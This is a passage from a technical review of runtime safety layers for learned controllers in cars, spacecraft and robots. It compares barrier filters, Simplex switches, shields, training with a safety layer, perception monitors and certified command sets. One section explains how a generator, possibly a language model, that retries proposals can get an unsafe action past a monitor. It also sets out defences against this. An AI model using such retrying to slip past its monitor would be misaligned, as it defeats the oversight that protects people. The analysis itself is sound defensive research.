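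At 35 m from the obstacle, this filter would brake the car at about 1 m/s², as in the first example, if its plan covered the roughly 3.4 seconds the car needs to stop. If the backup set contains only stationary states, a one-second plan can't stop a car travelling faster than 6 m/s, and a two-second plan can't stop one going faster than 12 m/s.

The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) compares how the methods divide their work between design and operation. A barrier function is easier to obtain than a Hamilton-Jacobi value function but generally covers less of the true safe set, and both take little computation to evaluate afterwards. A predictive filter needs no large safe set, but it has to plan a trajectory in every cycle. Autenrieb and colleagues replaced planning ahead with a learned estimate, and their filter needed less computation during operation than the predictive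 filter they tested.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that small errors in the model can leave a predictive filter with no solution and put the machine at risk. They add a second optimization problem, which always has a solution because its plan may break the state limits at a penalty. Solving it guides the machine back to states where the original filter works, although the machine may break a safety limit on the way.

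### When no command is permitted

If the quadratic program has no solution, the machine gets no command. The usual cause is an $h$ that ignores what the actuators can do. If an engineer leaves out the stopping distance and uses $h = d$, the barrier condition places no limit on the command, because the distance changes at the rate $-v$, which doesn't contain the acceleration. One common repair, a high-order barrier function, applies the condition twice. It first requires $v \le kd$ for some constant $k$, then treats $kd - v$ as the margin to protect.

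With $k = 1$, a car travelling at 20 m/s may come as close as 20 m to the obstacle. At that distance, the second condition requires it to brake at 20 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 6 m/s², so no command they can carry out satisfies the condition. Lowering $k$ to 0.3 solves the problem at speeds up to 20 m/s, but at 20 m/s the car must then stay at least 66.7 m away, twice its stopping distance.

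*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives tests that an engineer can run beforehand to find the states and constants for which a solution exists. For some linear systems, it also gives an exact formula for the filter, so no solver is needed. The results apply only to machines described by linear equations, which excludes most vehicles near their limits.

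Safety rules that are reasonable individually can still conflict. In the earlier example of a lorry following the car, the obstacle ahead may require harder braking than the lorry behind allows. Hobbs and colleagues give a condition for a solution to exist (equation 31), but it does not rule out such conflicts because it checks each constraint separately. If one constraint requires at least 5 m/s² of braking and another permits at most 4 m/s², both pass the check, but no command satisfies both. The condition should require a single command that satisfies all the constraints.

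A filter can also leave a machine safe but stuck. Suppose a robot wants to reach a point directly behind a wall. Its controller commands it straight ahead, and the filter removes the part of the command that points into the wall. Nothing is left, so the robot stops and stays there as long as the controller keeps giving the same command. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) characterises such unwanted resting points, and cases where the filtered machine circles endlessly or moves away without limit.

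Giving the filter more than one proposal may help. *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) considers networks that propose several manoeuvres, such as passing on the left or the right. In a simulated episode with a wall across the path, a filter that took all the proposals into account redirected the vehicle towards a feasible route on the left. This single illustrative episode shows that the idea can work, but not how often it does.

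### Switches and filters in direct comparison

Dunlap and colleagues tested two versions of a switch and two of a barrier filter. In each pair, one version used a precomputed safe set and the other used a simulated fallback. A simulated 12 kg spacecraft approached its target from 9.85 km away under an aggressive controller that ignored the speed limits. All four safety layers kept the spacecraft within those limits. The table gives each layer's average computing time over 100 simulations, relative to the fastest.

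| Safety layer | Precomputed safe set | Simulated fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 1.00 | 11.31 |
| Filter | 3.25 | 13.33 |

Simulating the fallback therefore took far more computation than using a filter, which added only 18% when the safety layer was already running a simulation.

The switch with the simulated fallback chattered, while both filters intervened smoothly and kept the spacecraft away from the boundary. The other switch was also fairly smooth, but its fallback calculated the command that would hold the spacecraft exactly at the limit, so it worked more like a filter than a typical switch. The problem was unusually easy because the thrusters were strong enough to make every state within the speed limits safe.

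Filters did worse in a more recent comparison of three safety layers that used the same fallback controller (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026, *Backup-Based Safety Filters*). The first was a barrier filter that simulates the fallback. The second was a switch that checks whether the fallback could take over after one more step. The third, called gatekeeper, was a switch that searches for the longest time the primary controller could continue before a safe handover.

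In the first test, a robot had to travel along a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through at twice the robot's top speed. The robot's fallback was to drive to a pocket in the side wall. In the second test, a car drove along a clear motorway lane. Its fallback was to move two lanes over, and another vehicle was moving in the lane between. The results are averages over five simulated trials.

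| Test | Safety layer | Primary controller's command unchanged | Goal reached | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | Barrier filter | 28.8% | No | 10.33 ms |
| Hallway | One-step switch | 55.3% | No | 1.31 ms |
| Hallway | Gatekeeper | 87.5% | Yes | 10.86 ms |
| Motorway | Barrier filter | 60.8% | Yes | 27.90 ms |
| Motorway | One-step switch | 67.5% | Yes | 2.64 ms |
| Motorway | Gatekeeper | 100% | Yes | 3.63 ms |

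In the hallway, the filter and the one-step switch sent the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. Gatekeeper sent it there only once, then let it continue to the goal. Checking gatekeeper's possible handover times in parallel cut its computing time in the hallway to 1.30 ms. On the motorway, the filter and the one-step switch started unnecessary lane changes.

The percentages exaggerate how intrusive the filter was, because they count a slight correction the same as a complete takeover. Measuring how far each layer changed the commands would have been a fairer comparison. But the failure to get through the hallway, which doesn't depend on how intervention is measured, shows that a filter built around a poor fallback can be as restrictive as a switch.

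Gatekeeper's advantage also depends on the primary controller behaving as predicted. Gatekeeper can accept a state from which the fallback could not recover immediately, if it predicts that the primary controller will first drive the machine to a better one. If that prediction is wrong, the decision may be unsafe, which is the same difficulty as trusting a network to complete a swerve. Kim and colleagues used conventional primary controllers that were easy to simulate. Predicting the behavior of a network that steers from camera images would mean predicting the images too. One of the four researchers, Dimitra Panagou, also helped develop gatekeeper, so an independent test with a learned controller would be valuable.

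Neither comparison shows which design is easier to approve. A switch with a precomputed safe set needs little more than a prediction and a comparison, whereas a filter may also need correct derivatives and a solver that finishes on time. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025), on a US Air Force Research Laboratory project, describes the advanced filters as especially difficult to program by hand. Jäger and colleagues prefer Simplex for small onboard computers, citing chattering in barrier filters and the computing power that optimisation requires. Dunlap and colleagues recommend switches where computing power is scarce. They recommend filters for physical tests and operational use where the computer can keep up, because filters interfere less and handle several constraints better.

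A filter still needs a backup controller and a switch to activate it. A filter with a precomputed safe set can run without a backup in normal operation, but Hobbs and colleagues advise having one ready for cycles in which the solver finds no solution.

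## Training a controller behind a safety layer

Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that some researchers used to find switching rules, can also train the primary controller. Many of the controller's early commands are bad, which is harmless in a simulator but could wreck a real car. Engineers can run the safety layer during training to prevent crashes, or train the controller alone and add the layer only when the car goes into service.

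If the layer is active during training, engineers have to decide what the network should learn from an override. In the running example, the network asks to accelerate 35 m from the obstacle and the fallback brakes instead. The training data could record

- the request to accelerate, with whatever reward the braking earned,
- the request to accelerate, with a penalty, or
- the braking, as though the network had chosen it.

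From the first record, the network learns that accelerating towards an obstacle leads to a good outcome, which is true only while the safety layer works. The second makes the network less likely to request that acceleration. The third gives it an example of a safe command but doesn't indicate that its own command was wrong.

### Shields built from written rules

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) generate the safety layer, which they call a shield, automatically from written rules. The rules use linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "at the next step" to ordinary logic, so they can restrict sequences of actions as well as states. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a rule against choosing a particular action three times in a row.

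One example from Alshiekh and colleagues is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. They build the shield in four steps.

1. Software translates the rules into an automaton, a set of states and transitions that tracks whether the controller has kept them.
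2. Engineers supply a second automaton, a coarse model of everything the environment might do.
3. The software combines the two into a game. On each turn the environment does anything its model allows and the controller picks an action. The controller loses if it breaks a rule.
4. The software finds every state from which the controller can avoid losing forever. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to lead to one of these states.

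These winning states are a safe set for a machine with finitely many states. The tank's game has 602 states, and the software produced the shield in less than a second. The shield won't open the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, enough to bring a tank at 94 litres to its limit.

A shield can be placed before the learner, where it provides a list of safe actions to choose from, or after the learner, where it replaces an unsafe action with a safe one. For the second arrangement, Alshiekh and colleagues consider recording the rejected action with either the ordinary reward or a penalty. The shield is still necessary after training in both cases, because the ordinary reward gives the learner no reason to avoid unsafe actions, and a penalty does not guarantee that it has learned to avoid them all.

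In their simulation of a car driving round a block, the shielded learner never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end. Penalties did not always help. In one grid world, the only learner to find the best route had a shield and received no penalties. It ranked three actions at a time, and the shield chose from them. Like other safety layers, a shield is only as reliable as the engineers' model of the environment.

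### Taking the layer away

*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) tested whether controllers come to depend on a safety layer. The researchers trained 880 controllers, ten for each combination of task, learning algorithm, safety layer and training set-up, then ran each one 100 times with the layer and 100 times without it.

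The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 m from its target and had to come within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s. Its speed limit fell as it approached, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 m. For docking, the researchers tried switches and barrier filters, each with either a precomputed safe set or a simulated fallback.

They used two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC. SAC seldom learned to dock under any set-up, probably in part because the rewards were chosen for PPO, so its docking results are of little use for judging safety layers. The table shows PPO's results for two-dimensional docking with a switch that simulates the fallback.

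| Training set-up | Docked, layer on | Docked, layer off | Steps over the limit per run, layer off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 144 |
| No layer, penalty for speeding | 91% | 93% | 1 |
| Layer, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 148 |
| Layer, penalty for overrides | 73% | 46% | 148 |
| Layer, override recorded as the network's own command | 2% | 0% | 90 |

Hamilton and colleagues call a controller dependent if its performance drops significantly when the layer is removed. They conclude that training with a layer always risks dependence, although whether it develops varies with the random seed used in training. They also write that only controllers trained with the layer can become dependent. The first row of the table contradicts this, because those controllers never trained with the layer and still fell from 73% to 27% without it. A drop therefore doesn't show that training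 with the layer caused the dependence. These controllers may never have learned to respect the speed limit, because nothing in their training penalised speeding.

The docking rate can also fail to show that a controller depends on the safety layer. With a precomputed switch and no penalty, controllers docked in 85% of runs with the layer and 83% without it, but without the layer they broke the speed limit on an average of 155 steps out of 230.

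Penalising overrides often helped, but the result varied with the type of safety layer. The next table shows how often PPO controllers docked after training with that penalty.

| Layer used in training | 2D, layer on | 2D, layer off | 3D, layer on | 3D, layer off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch, precomputed safe set | 88% | 89% | 94% | 93% |
| Switch, simulated fallback | 73% | 46% | 89% | 92% |
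| Filter, precomputed safe set | 93% | 80% | 89% | 89% |
| Filter, simulated fallback | 95% | 77% | 3% | 0% |

Hamilton and colleagues recommend the precomputed switch for training. They suggest that switches work better because intervening only at the last moment lets the learner explore more. The failure in the last row probably reflects a fault in the filter or its tuning, since the filter intervened on nearly every step. It also lowered the results of controllers trained without any layer from 80% to 3%.

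The experiment provides limited evidence about penalties. The override penalty was 0.001 per step, while the speeding penalty was at least 0.1. A larger override penalty might have prevented more of the dependence, but the researchers leave testing this to future work. The results were also noisy. In two dimensions, controllers trained with the speeding penalty and tested without a safety layer docked in 68% to 93% of runs across four batches with nominally the same set-up.

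Recording the override as the network's own command was clearly a bad choice for PPO. Even on the easy pendulum task, controllers trained this way lasted an average of 65 steps without the safety layer, while the other PPO controllers balanced for all 200 steps with or without it.

### Neural Simplex

*Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) continues training the controller after it goes into service. In the original Simplex design, a rejected controller stayed off until someone re-enabled it. Neural Simplex retrains the network while the fallback operates the system, then returns control to the network.

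1. The network proposes a command from which the fallback could not recover, and the monitor switches to the fallback.
2. A simulator works out where the rejected command would have led. The training data record that command with a large penalty, although the machine never carried it out.
3. While the fallback is in control, the network keeps proposing commands. The simulator evaluates each one, and the learning algorithm updates the network.
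4. When a reverse-switching condition is met, the network takes over again.

The data never include the fallback's commands, because copying them could teach the network to drive as cautiously as the fallback. Phan and colleagues compared training on the fallback's commands with training on penalised commands, using a simulated pendulum and two learning algorithms. Networks trained on the fallback's commands proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, while those trained on penalised commands never did. The penalised training also ended each run after an override, so the choice of commands may not explain the whole difference. The result is still consistent with that of Hamilton and colleagues, whose networks did poorly when overrides were recorded as the network's own commands.

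Phan and colleagues offer two rules for returning control to the retrained network, which they call reverse switching. The first simulates the network for several steps and returns control if the monitor would not have to intervene. The second returns control when the machine is far enough from any state in which the monitor would intervene. The paper's general formula for the second rule mistakenly uses the distance to the farthest such state instead of the nearest ("sup" instead of "inf"), so it could return control right at the boundary of those states.

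The rule they used for a simulated rover does not have this error. The rover's top speed is 0.8 m/s and its fallback brakes at 1.6 m/s². At top speed, the fallback takes over if the next step would bring the rover within 0.41 m of an obstacle, which allows for 0.2 m of braking and a margin. Control returns only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The extra 0.4 m, which is the distance the rover can cover in five control steps, keeps the two controllers from alternating rapidly.

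The rover had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 updates to the network. Phan and colleagues then tested the network from 1,000 starting points without the fallback, ending a run if the network proposed an unrecoverable command.

| Training | Reached target | Unrecoverable command | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training (5 million steps) | 865 | 100 | 35 |
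| Plus 20,000 online updates | 872 | 79 | 49 |
| Plus 71,000 online updates | 970 | 8 | 22 |
| Plus 71,000 more steps of ordinary training | 668 | 108 | 224 |
| Plus 3 million more steps of ordinary training | 879 | 78 | 43 |

Online retraining worked better, probably because it concentrated on the situations in which the network had failed, whereas ordinary training started from random positions. The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the improvement may be smaller where obstacles are arranged differently.

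The second case study was an artificial pancreas, which delivers insulin to people with type 1 diabetes. A controller can't take back an excessive dose, so the fallback turns off the pump. A state is recoverable if blood glucose would stay above 4 mmol/L with the pump off. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 simulated runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In separate tests without the fallback, the undertrained network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs and the retrained one in none. The paper reports only 61 updates to the network, although each of the 250 takeovers should have produced at least one.

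### Using the room inside the safe set

A network trained with a safety layer can also learn to take advantage of the choices the layer allows. In *Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026), the network chooses both a command and how long to hold it. Holding a command longer saves computation and communication, but an unstable machine can fall over before the next update.

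The fallback is a linear controller that multiplies each state variable by a fixed number and adds up the results. The monitor predicts the machine's tilt at the end of the chosen interval. If the predicted tilt exceeds a threshold, the fallback acts instead of the network, and the next update comes after the shortest interval. The threshold is below the angle at which the fallback's output would exceed what the actuators can deliver. Each override reduces the network's reward by 100 points, and longer intervals add a bonus.

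The trained networks updated much less often than a classical method that chooses each interval with a stability formula.

| Machine | Average interval, classical method | Learned, layer in training | Learned, no layer in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.202 s | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Pole on a cart | 0.212 s | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Planar quadrotor | 0.080 s | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

A linear controller that updated at a fixed interval, about as long as the network's average, lost control of all three machines within a few seconds. The network kept control by updating often in difficult states and less often near balance, but the machines strayed further than under the classical method. By the paper's measure of total deviation, the pendulum's tilt was about 23 times as large. The network gave up safety margin to make fewer updates, as its reward encouraged.

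Haroon and colleagues prove that the fallback reduces an energy-like quantity on a linear model of each of these three machines. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove the tilt will stay within its limit. For a more complex quadrotor with 12 state variables, even this proof fails at the chosen update interval. The trained network still never triggered an override in the reported tests.

### Choosing between the two

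Safe exploration is the clearest reason to train with the safety layer. It is essential if the learner has to practise on a real vehicle, and a penalty cannot replace the layer, because the learner has to break a rule before it can be penalised. This advantage largely disappears in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. All four experimental studies here used simulations, so they offer little direct evidence about training on real vehicles, where the layer would matter most.

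Another argument is that the network and the layer should learn to work as a pair. The longer intervals found by Haroon and colleagues support this. When they replaced the override with an adjustable penalty, the intervals were 21% to 52% shorter on the three simpler machines, and violation rates reached as high as 35%. But the penalty alone did just as well on the 12-variable quadrotor, where they used a different learning algorithm. The docking results also suggest that the network and the layer need not train together. When controllers trained with only a speeding penalty were first run with a layer, their docking rate changed by less than three percentage points in seven of the eight combinations of layer and task. The exception was the filter that intervened on every step.

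Training without the layer is meant to make the controller less dangerous if the layer fails. The best evidence for this comes from the docking controllers trained without the layer but with a penalty for speeding, which broke the speed limit on only about one step per run. Even that is too often for a controller that has to be safe by itself. Phan and colleagues found that their retrained networks became safer when tested without the layer, so training with a layer need not make a controller depend on it.

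Claims that safe training also produces better controllers need especially careful checking. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to reproduce earlier studies, they found that the safe method had easier starting conditions or better tuning in some of them. Almost all the claimed improvement disappeared once they corrected for these differences.

For a car, the evidence favours training first in a simulator without the safety layer and penalising every violation. Engineers could then add the layer and retrain the network on the commands the layer rejects. Hamilton and colleagues list comparing retraining with correction during training as future work. If the first stage must happen on a real car, the layer should be on from the start, with a penalty for each override. In either case, engineers should test the finished network in simulation with the layer off, and under changed conditions. When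 Haroon and colleagues reduced the mass of their pole-and-cart machine by 30%, the override rate rose from almost zero to 14%, so a network that rarely needs the layer in normal conditions may still need it when conditions change.

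## What the monitor can know

The safety proofs for switches and filters assume that the monitor has the machine's true state and a correct model of how the machine moves. A real monitor has only measurements and an incomplete model. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the machine deviates significantly from it.

### Small errors and missing obstacles

Suppose the car's brakes deliver the full 6 m/s², but its sensors may be wrong by up to 2 m in distance and 0.5 m/s in speed. When the sensors read 20 m/s, the car may be moving at 20.5 m/s. With the same delays as before, it may also accelerate for another 0.3 s.

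1. Its speed rises to 21.1 m/s, and meanwhile it covers 6.2 m.
2. Braking from 21.1 m/s at 6 m/s² takes $21.1^2/12 = 37.1$ m.
3. Adding 2 m for the distance error gives a total of 45.3 m.

The switching distance therefore rises from 41.5 m to 45.3 m. Each error accounts for about half of the increase. If the monitor kept the old threshold, the car could hit the obstacle at 6.8 m/s.

This margin works only because the errors have a limit. If the sensors never detect the obstacle, the monitor has no distance to compare with the threshold, so raising the threshold to 100 m would not help. If they detect it late, at 25 m, the car will hit it at nearly 13 m/s even if the monitor orders full braking at once.

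One defence is to measure how far ahead the sensors have confirmed that the road is clear, and to treat everything beyond that point as an obstacle. The car then has to slow down in fog and before blind bends. It is still in danger if the sensors wrongly confirm that a stretch of road is clear. Zheng and colleagues recommend a similar rule for perception software, which should report "unknown" instead of guessing when it lacks good evidence.

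### Building error bounds into the safety layer

A reach-tube monitor starts from all the states that the measurements allow, and it can narrow them down by combining successive measurements. Suppose a car measures a distance of 60 m, give or take 2 m, while travelling at a steady speed between 19.5 and 20.5 m/s. Half a second later, the distance must be between 47.75 and 52.25 m. If the new measurement is 49 m, with the same margin of error, that measurement alone gives a range of 47 to 51 m. Combining the two ranges leaves 47.75 to 51 m, and the monitor uses the shortest distance, 47.75 m. This method, called set-membership estimation, gives correct ranges whenever the error limits are correct.

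Handling errors in the model requires a robust safe set, which the machine can stay inside despite any disturbance within stated limits. Suppose wind and slope can add or remove up to 0.5 m/s² of acceleration. Full braking then guarantees only 5.5 m/s², and at 20 m/s the safe set begins at 36.4 m instead of 33.3 m. A filter must satisfy the barrier condition for every possible disturbance, but Hobbs and colleagues show that if the possible disturbances form a shape with flat faces, the filter only has to check the corners. The car has two corners, the strongest forward and backward pushes.

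A monitor that simulates the fallback needs a reach tube. For some machines, Hobbs and colleagues can compute one by running a single simulation of a system with twice as many variables. The result is a box containing every reachable state. For the car, this means simulating two cars, one as near and fast as the limits allow and the other as far and slow as they allow.

Robust safe sets allow for disturbances but treat the measured state as exact. To allow for measurement error, the filter has to satisfy the barrier condition in every state consistent with the measurement. At a measured distance of 50 m and speed of 20 m/s, the filter with $\gamma = 1$ braked at 1 m/s². With errors of up to 2 m and 0.5 m/s, it has to brake for the worst case, 48 m and 20.5 m/s, at 2.2 m/s².

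For machines whose worst case is less obvious, *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) tightens the barrier condition by a margin that covers the largest possible error in the state estimate. Part of the margin grows with the size of the command, because an error in the estimate also causes an error in the command's predicted effect. The paper relates a learned perception model's worst error to the density of its training data, so the margin must be larger where examples were scarce. *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Singletary and colleagues, 2021) combines the method with backup sets and tests it on a Segway that estimates its state with a stereo camera.

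These allowances can make a machine very cautious. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) uses a learned term to reduce the caution and the computing time. Experiments suggest that this method is comparably safe, but they are weaker evidence than a proof.

### Bounds learned from past errors

Engineers cannot derive a neural network's largest error from physics, so they have to estimate it from data. Conformal prediction does this by ranking past errors. If engineers check one distance estimate on each of 99 drives and the 95th smallest error is 2 m, then an estimate on a new drive will be off by at most 2 m with a probability of at least 95%. The method works for any distribution of errors, provided the new drive comes from the same conditions as the old ones.

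Conditions often change. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives traffic density, visibility and social norms as examples, and concludes that engineers cannot simply reuse calibration data from training. The robot's own actions can also change how others behave. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) acknowledges that its guarantees may fail when this happens, and suggests switching to a more conservative filter when the robot's inferences about others are unreliable.

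Adaptive methods keep adjusting the bound during operation. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) uses one to decide when a learned safety filter should take over. The method limits how often, on average over time, the true value falls outside the predicted range. At a 5% limit, this could happen for three minutes in every hour, including the minutes just before a collision. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) raises this limitation and proposes bounds that hold at every moment.

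Engineers can also test the complete system instead of deriving error bounds. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) counts failed runs from random starting states, as Lin and Bansal did for learned safe sets, but draws those states from deployment conditions. By its formula, 1,000 runs without a failure give 95% confidence that at least 99.7% of runs are safe. But the results depend on the primary controller's behavior, so engineers would need to repeat the runs after retraining that controller.

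Separate 95% ranges for several variables also do not give a 95% joint range. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that if 13 variables each have an independent 95% range, all 13 are within their ranges only 51% of the time.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and missed objects

A monitor can also look for inputs on which the perception network is likely to fail. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of monitor and applies them to a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing.

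- An operational design domain monitor checks that the aircraft is in the conditions the system was designed for, such as the right weather and position.
- An out-of-distribution monitor rejects images that differ from the training data.
- An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for signs that this particular network is making an error, often in its internal activity.

Unfamiliar input is only a rough sign of error. Dario and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that a network may handle a new kind of image correctly and fail on a familiar kind. To catch a missed obstacle, the monitor needs to detect the error itself rather than just unfamiliar input.

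*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested this on real driving data. A standard neural network searched lidar scans for road users, and the monitor had to flag each scan in which the network missed at least one in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide ahead of the car. The monitor summarises the activity of the network's inner layers with simple statistics and examines four successive scans, which cover 1.5 seconds. The network missed at least one road user in the corridor in 918 of the 6,019 test scans. The table shows the false-alarm rate at four settings, with approximate counts calculated from the rates.

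| Failures detected | False-alarm rate | Failures missed (of 918) | False alarms (of 5,101 good scans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 459 | 1,220 |
| 80% | 50% | 184 | 2,560 |
| 90% | 64% | 92 | 3,270 |
| 95% | 76% | 46 | 3,870 |

At the 90% setting, about four in five alarms are false. The data contain two scans per second, so a car that braked at every alarm would brake more than once a second on average. Yatbaz and colleagues offer their monitor as a warning signal that takes little computation, not as a safety mechanism on its own. Their task was also strict in one respect, because it counted a road user as missed if the network placed it more than 3 m from its true position, whether or not it was in the car's way.

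Ranking the scans by the network's highest confidence score in each did worse than chance at identifying those with missed objects, probably because busy scenes contain both more missed objects and more objects that the network detects with high confidence. Examining four scans together instead of one raised the monitor's score only slightly, from 0.686 to 0.704, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

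Scores of this kind average over all possible thresholds, but a monitor in service uses only one. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), the detector with the best overall score also had the fewest false alarms for eight of nine types of anomaly when set to detect 95% of anomalies. *RAPT* (2026) set a much stricter limit for humanoid robots, allowing false alarms in only 0.5% of episodes. Several detectors with reasonable overall scores lost much of their sensitivity at that limit. In simulation, the detection rate of RAPT's own detector was 34 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative.

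Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays true ones. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) describes this trade-off for a monitor that compares the predicted and actual movements of other road users. At 20 m/s, a car travels another 10 m for each extra half-second the monitor waits.

### Sharing one perception system

A monitor that gets its list of obstacles from the primary controller's perception network offers little protection against that network's mistakes. If the network misses a stopped lorry, the primary controller commands acceleration, and the monitor allows it because the lorry is missing from its list. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a common-mode failure and attributes it to shared representations and data. A second network trained on the same data could miss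 the same lorry.

Perception Simplex gives the safety layer its own detector, which groups lidar points by their geometry, without a neural network (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026, *Synergistic Simplex*). If the lidar works, the detector is certain to find any obstacle at distance $x$ whose height is at least $kx + b$, where $k$ and $b$ depend on the sensor and the algorithm. For example, if $k$ is 0.01 and $b$ is 0.1 m, it finds every obstacle at least half a metre tall within 40 m. With the delays in the running example, a car can then travel at up to 19.6 m/s and still stop for all such obstacles, but the guarantee does not cover lower ones.

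This detector can detect an object but not identify its lane, so the car may brake for a vehicle parked in the next lane. Bansal and colleagues want the safety layer to use lane markings found by the learned system, which runtime assurance normally forbids. They draw the software as a graph whose arrows show where faults can spread, and divide the learned functions into three groups.

- Independent functions have no path to or from the learned obstacle detector. The safety layer may use them, because a fault in the obstacle detector cannot reach it that way.
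- Upstream functions feed the obstacle detector. The safety layer may not use them, because one fault could then disable both detectors.
- Downstream functions receive the obstacle detector's output. The analysis excludes them because using them would create a loop.

The guarantee for independent functions holds only when obstacle detection alone fails. If lane detection fails too, Bansal and colleagues describe the added risk as marginal, but under their formula it can be large. Suppose a lane fault causes an accident with probability 0.1, an undetected obstacle causes one with probability 0.5, and a lane fault misleads the safety layer with probability 0.8. When both learned functions fail, the chance of an accident is 0.10 with the original Perception Simplex, 0.46 with the version that uses lane information, and 0.55 with no safety layer.

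How often lane and obstacle detection fail together therefore matters a great deal. Bansal and colleagues treat the two as independent in TransFuser++, a single end-to-end driving network. This is doubtful because both outputs rely on features that the network computes from the same camera and lidar data. A fault in those shared layers, which are upstream of both outputs, could hide an obstacle and also shift the lane boundary so that the safety layer ignores what its own lidar has found. By the paper's own rule for upstream functions, the safety layer should not use a lane output that depends on those layers. The guarantee also assumes that the sensors never fail and that obstacles are stationary, or at least not approaching.

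### Asking until the answer is yes

Even a monitor with its own sensors can lose its safety guarantee if the primary controller makes many proposals. In a draft preprint from September 2026, Wan and colleagues ask when a guarantee holds for every possible primary controller. They call the controller a generator because it may be a planner or a language model that produces many candidate actions.

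Suppose a planner wants to drive through one of several gaps between parked vehicles, all of which are too narrow. The monitor measures each gap separately and wrongly accepts a narrow one 5% of the time. The planner proposes one gap after another and takes the first that the monitor accepts. If the measurement errors are independent, the chance that it drives into a gap that is too narrow is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^k,$$

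which is 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. The planner needs no hostile intent, because planners normally try again after a rejection.

The risk added by retrying depends on how errors on different proposals are related. If a single measurement decides every proposal, further tries add no risk. If the errors never coincide, the probability of at least one error is 5% times the number of tries, or 50% after ten. Wan and colleagues therefore claim only that an error rate per proposal is a poor guide to the risk when the generator can keep choosing, not that retrying always increases the risk.

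The same problem can arise when a controller makes only one proposal per cycle. At ten cycles per second, a network that repeatedly proposes acceleration has ten proposals checked each second. The sensor noise differs each time and may eventually cause the monitor to accept one.

### Certifying a whole set of commands

In Wan and colleagues' solution, the monitor certifies a set of commands, with a single error probability for the whole set. The monitor succeeds only if every command in the set is viable, meaning that the command follows the safety rules and leaves the fallback able to recover. When the monitor succeeds, the generator can search the set for any length of time without finding an unsafe command.

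They prove that this condition is exact. If the machine carries out an unviable proposal, the set must have contained it, so the risk cannot exceed the probability of a flawed set. Conversely, a generator with access to the true state could pick the unviable command whenever the set contained one. The worst risk over all generators therefore equals the probability of a flawed set. The risk here is that of accepting an unviable proposal, which need not lead to an accident.

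One way to construct the certified set is to keep only the commands that are viable in every state the measurements allow. Ignoring delays, suppose the car measures a distance of 38.5 m and a speed of 20 m/s, with the same error limits as before. It could be as close as 36.5 m and moving as fast as 20.5 m/s. To remain able to stop after the next tenth of a second, it must brake at about 1.7 m/s² or harder, so the certified set contains exactly those commands. The network can propose a thousand accelerations without increasing the risk, because every check relies on the same assumption that the true state is within the error limits.

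For a complete run of $T$ control cycles, Wan and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \Gamma + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon_t + \eta.$$

- $\Gamma$ bounds the probability that the true state is ever outside the estimated set during the run.
- $\varepsilon_t$ bounds the probability that the monitor, at step $t$, certifies a command that is not viable throughout the estimated set.
- $\eta$ bounds the probability that the safety case made at design time fails, for example because the fallback does not work as its proof assumed.

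If none of these failures occurs, every accepted command is viable and every recovery starts from a state the fallback can handle. The total risk is therefore at most the sum of the three failure probabilities.

The middle term can grow quickly. An hour of driving has 36,000 cycles, so an error probability of one in a million per cycle adds up to 3.6%. Wan and colleagues recommend computing the certified set with a deterministic check, such as testing whether one region lies inside another. If the check is correct, every $\varepsilon_t$ is zero and only $\Gamma + \eta$ remains. The original Simplex is the special case in which the monitor has the exact state, so $\Gamma$ is zero too.

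### States that look the same

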